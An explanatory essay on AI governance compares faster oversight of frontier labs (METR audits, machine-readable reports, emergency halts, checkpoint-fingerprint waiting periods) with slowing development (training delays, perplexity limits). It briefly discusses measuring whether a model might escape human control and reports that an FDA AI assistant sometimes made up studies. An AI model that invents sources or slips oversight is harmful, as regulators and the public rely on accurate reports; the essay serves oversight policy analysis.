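Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, isn't independent enough and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its work depends on good relations with companies, and that this led it to offer participants a "silent exit option".

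METR's November assessment is some evidence against the charge of timidity, since METR concluded that Anthropic's public report had understated the acceleration. The charge about authority is harder to answer. In his September essay, Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank, unlike an AI company, can't remove the people overseeing it.

Oversight may be limited less by money than by a shortage of skilled staff. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, yet it still leaves some models untested because it lacks staff. Placing a team of six at each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord would take 36 specialists, and few people have the skills.

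Even a fully staffed team would have no agreed standard to audit against. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to speak of "verifying" safety, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. An evaluator can offer an expert judgement, but outsiders can't check it if the company redacts the supporting evidence.

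### Reports that computers can read

Regulators can get some information without an expert on site. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. A developer could send these figures to a regulator every week in a fixed, machine-readable format. That would cut the average wait for information by six weeks compared with quarterly reports.

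American power plants have worked this way since the 1990s. Monitors in the chimneys measure pollutants continuously, and the plants send hourly readings to the EPA each quarter in a format that software can check. If a monitor fails, the plant must fill the gap with figures that are usually too high, which gives it a reason to repair the monitor. An AI regulator could similarly assume the worst about any figure a developer leaves out. But "research performed by AI" is much harder to define than sulphur dioxide, and a developer could improve its figures by relabelling the work.

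Regulators could also use AI to read the reports they receive. In the earlier example of an office that gets 120 reports a year and can examine 40, a model could compare each report with the previous one and pick out those that need a person's attention. Staff would still have to check the results. When Claude models re-coded part of Zhu's study, their coding often differed from Zhu's on which changes a company had clearly announced. Staff at the US Food and Drug Administration told reporters that an AI assistant the agency introduced in 2025 sometimes made up studies.

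An office that used a developer's model to read that developer's reports would also depend on the company it oversees. It could run a rival's model as a check and have staff read a random sample of the reports that neither model flagged, though both precautions would take up some of the time saved by using a model.

### Power to act between reviews

Better information shortens only the measuring and reporting steps. To shorten the rest, somebody needs the power to act as soon as they receive a finding. Governments can already act very fast. In June 2026, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*).

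Aviation regulators have a more orderly version of this power. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded about 170 similar aircraft the next day, and nearly three weeks later it approved an inspection that each had to pass before returning to service. AI has no equivalent inspection, so an official who halts a model has no agreed way to decide when it can return to use.

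In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes letting the government use a defined procedure to block releases, training and internal use that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, responds in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland supports the power but doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgements, given the state of risk assessment.

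### What Anthropic has slowed down

The other option is to hold development back until oversight is ready. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Anthropic has since taken three steps, each of which leaves much activity unaffected.

| Step | Holds back | Leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
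| Delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the next model | The next model | Research with existing models |
| 14-day wait | Use of a new frontier model in research on making later models more capable | Other uses of the new model |
| Pause in general releases | Public access to new frontier models | Use inside the company |

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic wanted the six-week delay mainly to protect its model weights from theft and to improve alignment. No security incident prompted the delay.

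The pause in releases protects the public from misuse but does little about AI systems that speed up AI research, because that research happens inside the company. The 14-day wait is meant to address this problem. Amodei wants a law that sets the wait at 60 to 90 days for every frontier developer and lets an agency extend it.

### How a waiting period helps a review

Without a waiting period, a company can deploy a model while evaluators are still testing it. If the review takes 83 days, the model may be in use for 83 days before anyone outside the company knows the result. A 14-day wait shortens this period to 69 days, and a 90-day wait eliminates it.

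| Review | Time taken | Fits in 14 days? | Fits in 60 days? | Fits in 90 days? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One METR time horizon evaluation | 1–2 weeks at least | Barely | Yes | Yes |
| Outside comments by Anthropic's requested deadline | 30 days | No | Yes | Yes |
| METR's review of the August report's misalignment section | 67 days | No | No | Yes |
| METR's review of the February report's research section | 83 days | No | No | Yes |

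annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, explains how a law could enforce such a wait:

1. During training, the developer saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and sends an auditor a short digital fingerprint of its exact weights.
2. The waiting period starts when the developer files the fingerprint. It might begin at 10 days and rise to 90.
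3. Until it ends, the developer may use that checkpoint only for safety testing, though it may continue training it.
4. In an emergency, the auditor may release one named checkpoint early for a specific purpose, such as countering a harmful model.

The fingerprint lets the auditor check that the company deploys the same model it tested. Developers are allowed to keep training during the delay, because a ban would encourage them to save fewer checkpoints for testing and would let better methods pile up, causing a jump afterwards. annawang expects the delay to grow as models develop problems that take longer to find, such as those that appear only when many agents work together.

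Anthropic's commitment is looser, since it sets a number of days and doesn't require the review to be finished before the model is used. If the wait lasted until the evaluators reported, the review would always come first unless the wait reached a set maximum. The maximum would stop slow evaluators from blocking a model indefinitely.

### How much time would these steps buy?

The AI Futures Project has a model of how AI speeds up its own development. Better AI systems make research faster, and faster research produces better systems. Lifland used the model to estimate the effect of Anthropic's steps. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran it separately for superintelligence ("ASI") in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. The AI Futures Project's figures are medians.

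| Step | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that can do nearly all office work | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months later | About 3.5–5 months later | 126 days later |

The middle figures in the bottom row are Lifland's for a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland's only result for the six-week training delay is that dangerous capabilities arrive a median of 2 to 3 days later.

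That is only 5–7% of the 42 days. The estimate assumes that other research continues, so Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods and apply the improvements when the run starts. The delay also happens once, whereas a waiting period applies to every new generation. With a wait of *W* days, the AI doing research at time *t* is the one that existed at *t* − *W*. As progress accelerates, that older system lags further behind the newest one, so the wait has more effect. The effect is still modest because, as Gould and Bostock point out, researchers can use the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

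The estimates for waiting periods rest on generous assumptions. In his run with a 60-to-90-day wait, Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, whereas Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. The results also vary widely around the medians. Gould and Bostock's figures come from the same model as Lifland's, so they are not an independent check.

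Lifland thinks the 2 to 3 days are a slight underestimate and values the 14-day wait partly as practice for longer ones. A better defence of the training delay is that it gives Anthropic the six weeks it wanted to secure and align one particular model, a benefit the estimate doesn't measure. Anthropic gets that time even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without the delay. Amodei also calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a delay can set a company back and still do little to slow the field.

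These steps, though, would give overseers little extra time. In his September essay, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive. Gould and Bostock's 126 days is about a third of a year. A delay of that length would almost close the 129-day gap in the example at the start of this section, but only if it applied to the capability in question.

### Limits based on capability

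OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits that developers would adopt in common. Each would promise not to train past a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If a model gives the correct next pieces of text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

loss = −(1/*n*)(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

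perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower score is better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks perplexity is a much better measure than computation alone because it also reflects more efficient training. A perplexity limit would therefore not drift as training becomes more efficient, which is one reason compute thresholds do.

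In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan objects that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Perplexity doesn't measure the effects of that later stage of training, which teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code.

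Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much progress would continue under a limit. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, capability scores at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as scores at the frontier (interval 35% to 75%). On that estimate, reaching a given score under a limit would take about twice as long (1.3 to 2.9 times). Ivanov warns that the result may not carry over to the leading companies' models. The estimate is also a best case for the slowdown, since developers under a limit would put more effort into the stages it doesn't cover.

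Even so, doubling the time available would help an overseer far more than a six-week delay would. Perplexity could be one of several limits, alongside tests of finished models to catch what it misses.

### Objections to slowing down

The most common objection to slowing development is that rivals won't slow down. Amodei opposes a full stop partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and he wants to keep export controls to protect the American lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks safety will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the lead, and so wants a deal with China. The objection is therefore weak against requiring every American company to wait a few weeks, but strong against one country stopping alone for years.

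Delay also postpones benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. wolajacy (2026) adds in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI progress depends on investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause might become permanent. Short waits do little harm of this kind. If a 14-day wait sets AI back by only about a month, it delays the benefits by about a month too. A long pause would leave time for much more safety work, but it would risk losing much more of the benefits.

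Finally, companies that set their own pauses also decide when to end them. Amodei says Anthropic would extend the training delay if needed, but Anthropic itself would judge whether an extension was needed. The company calls the 14-day wait an experiment, and Zhu's study found that developers weakened existing commitments far more often than they strengthened them. A law could let an agency make these decisions instead. The AI Futures Project argues that the US government could already require companies to slow down, with little preparation.

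### Who favours which route?

The White House Accord relies on oversight through audits and internal controls, and does not call for slowing development. Nvidia signed it, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had spoken out against a slowdown earlier that month.

Others give priority to stopping. Häggström (2026) says in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that a company that may be about to destroy the world should stop, regardless of what its rivals do. But the blogger Scott Alexander has argued against unilateral stopping. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. The AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

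Many people want both faster oversight and slower development. Amodei's proposed law combines waiting periods with testing and embedded evaluators. Lifland supports all of these and also calls for an immediate pause in AI research. wolajacy comes closest to wanting neither, preferring even a moderate risk of extinction to never building superintelligence.

Much of the disagreement is about how much time is left. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, puts the median forecast for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 and argues that avoiding catastrophe may require a pause or a severe slowdown within 6 to 12 months. Correcting a single compute threshold could take 23 months on California's ordinary timetable. If Jurkovic is right, only action by the companies themselves, an emergency order or an unusually fast law could come in time. Someone who expects superintelligence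 in the 2040s has more reason to start by improving ordinary oversight processes.
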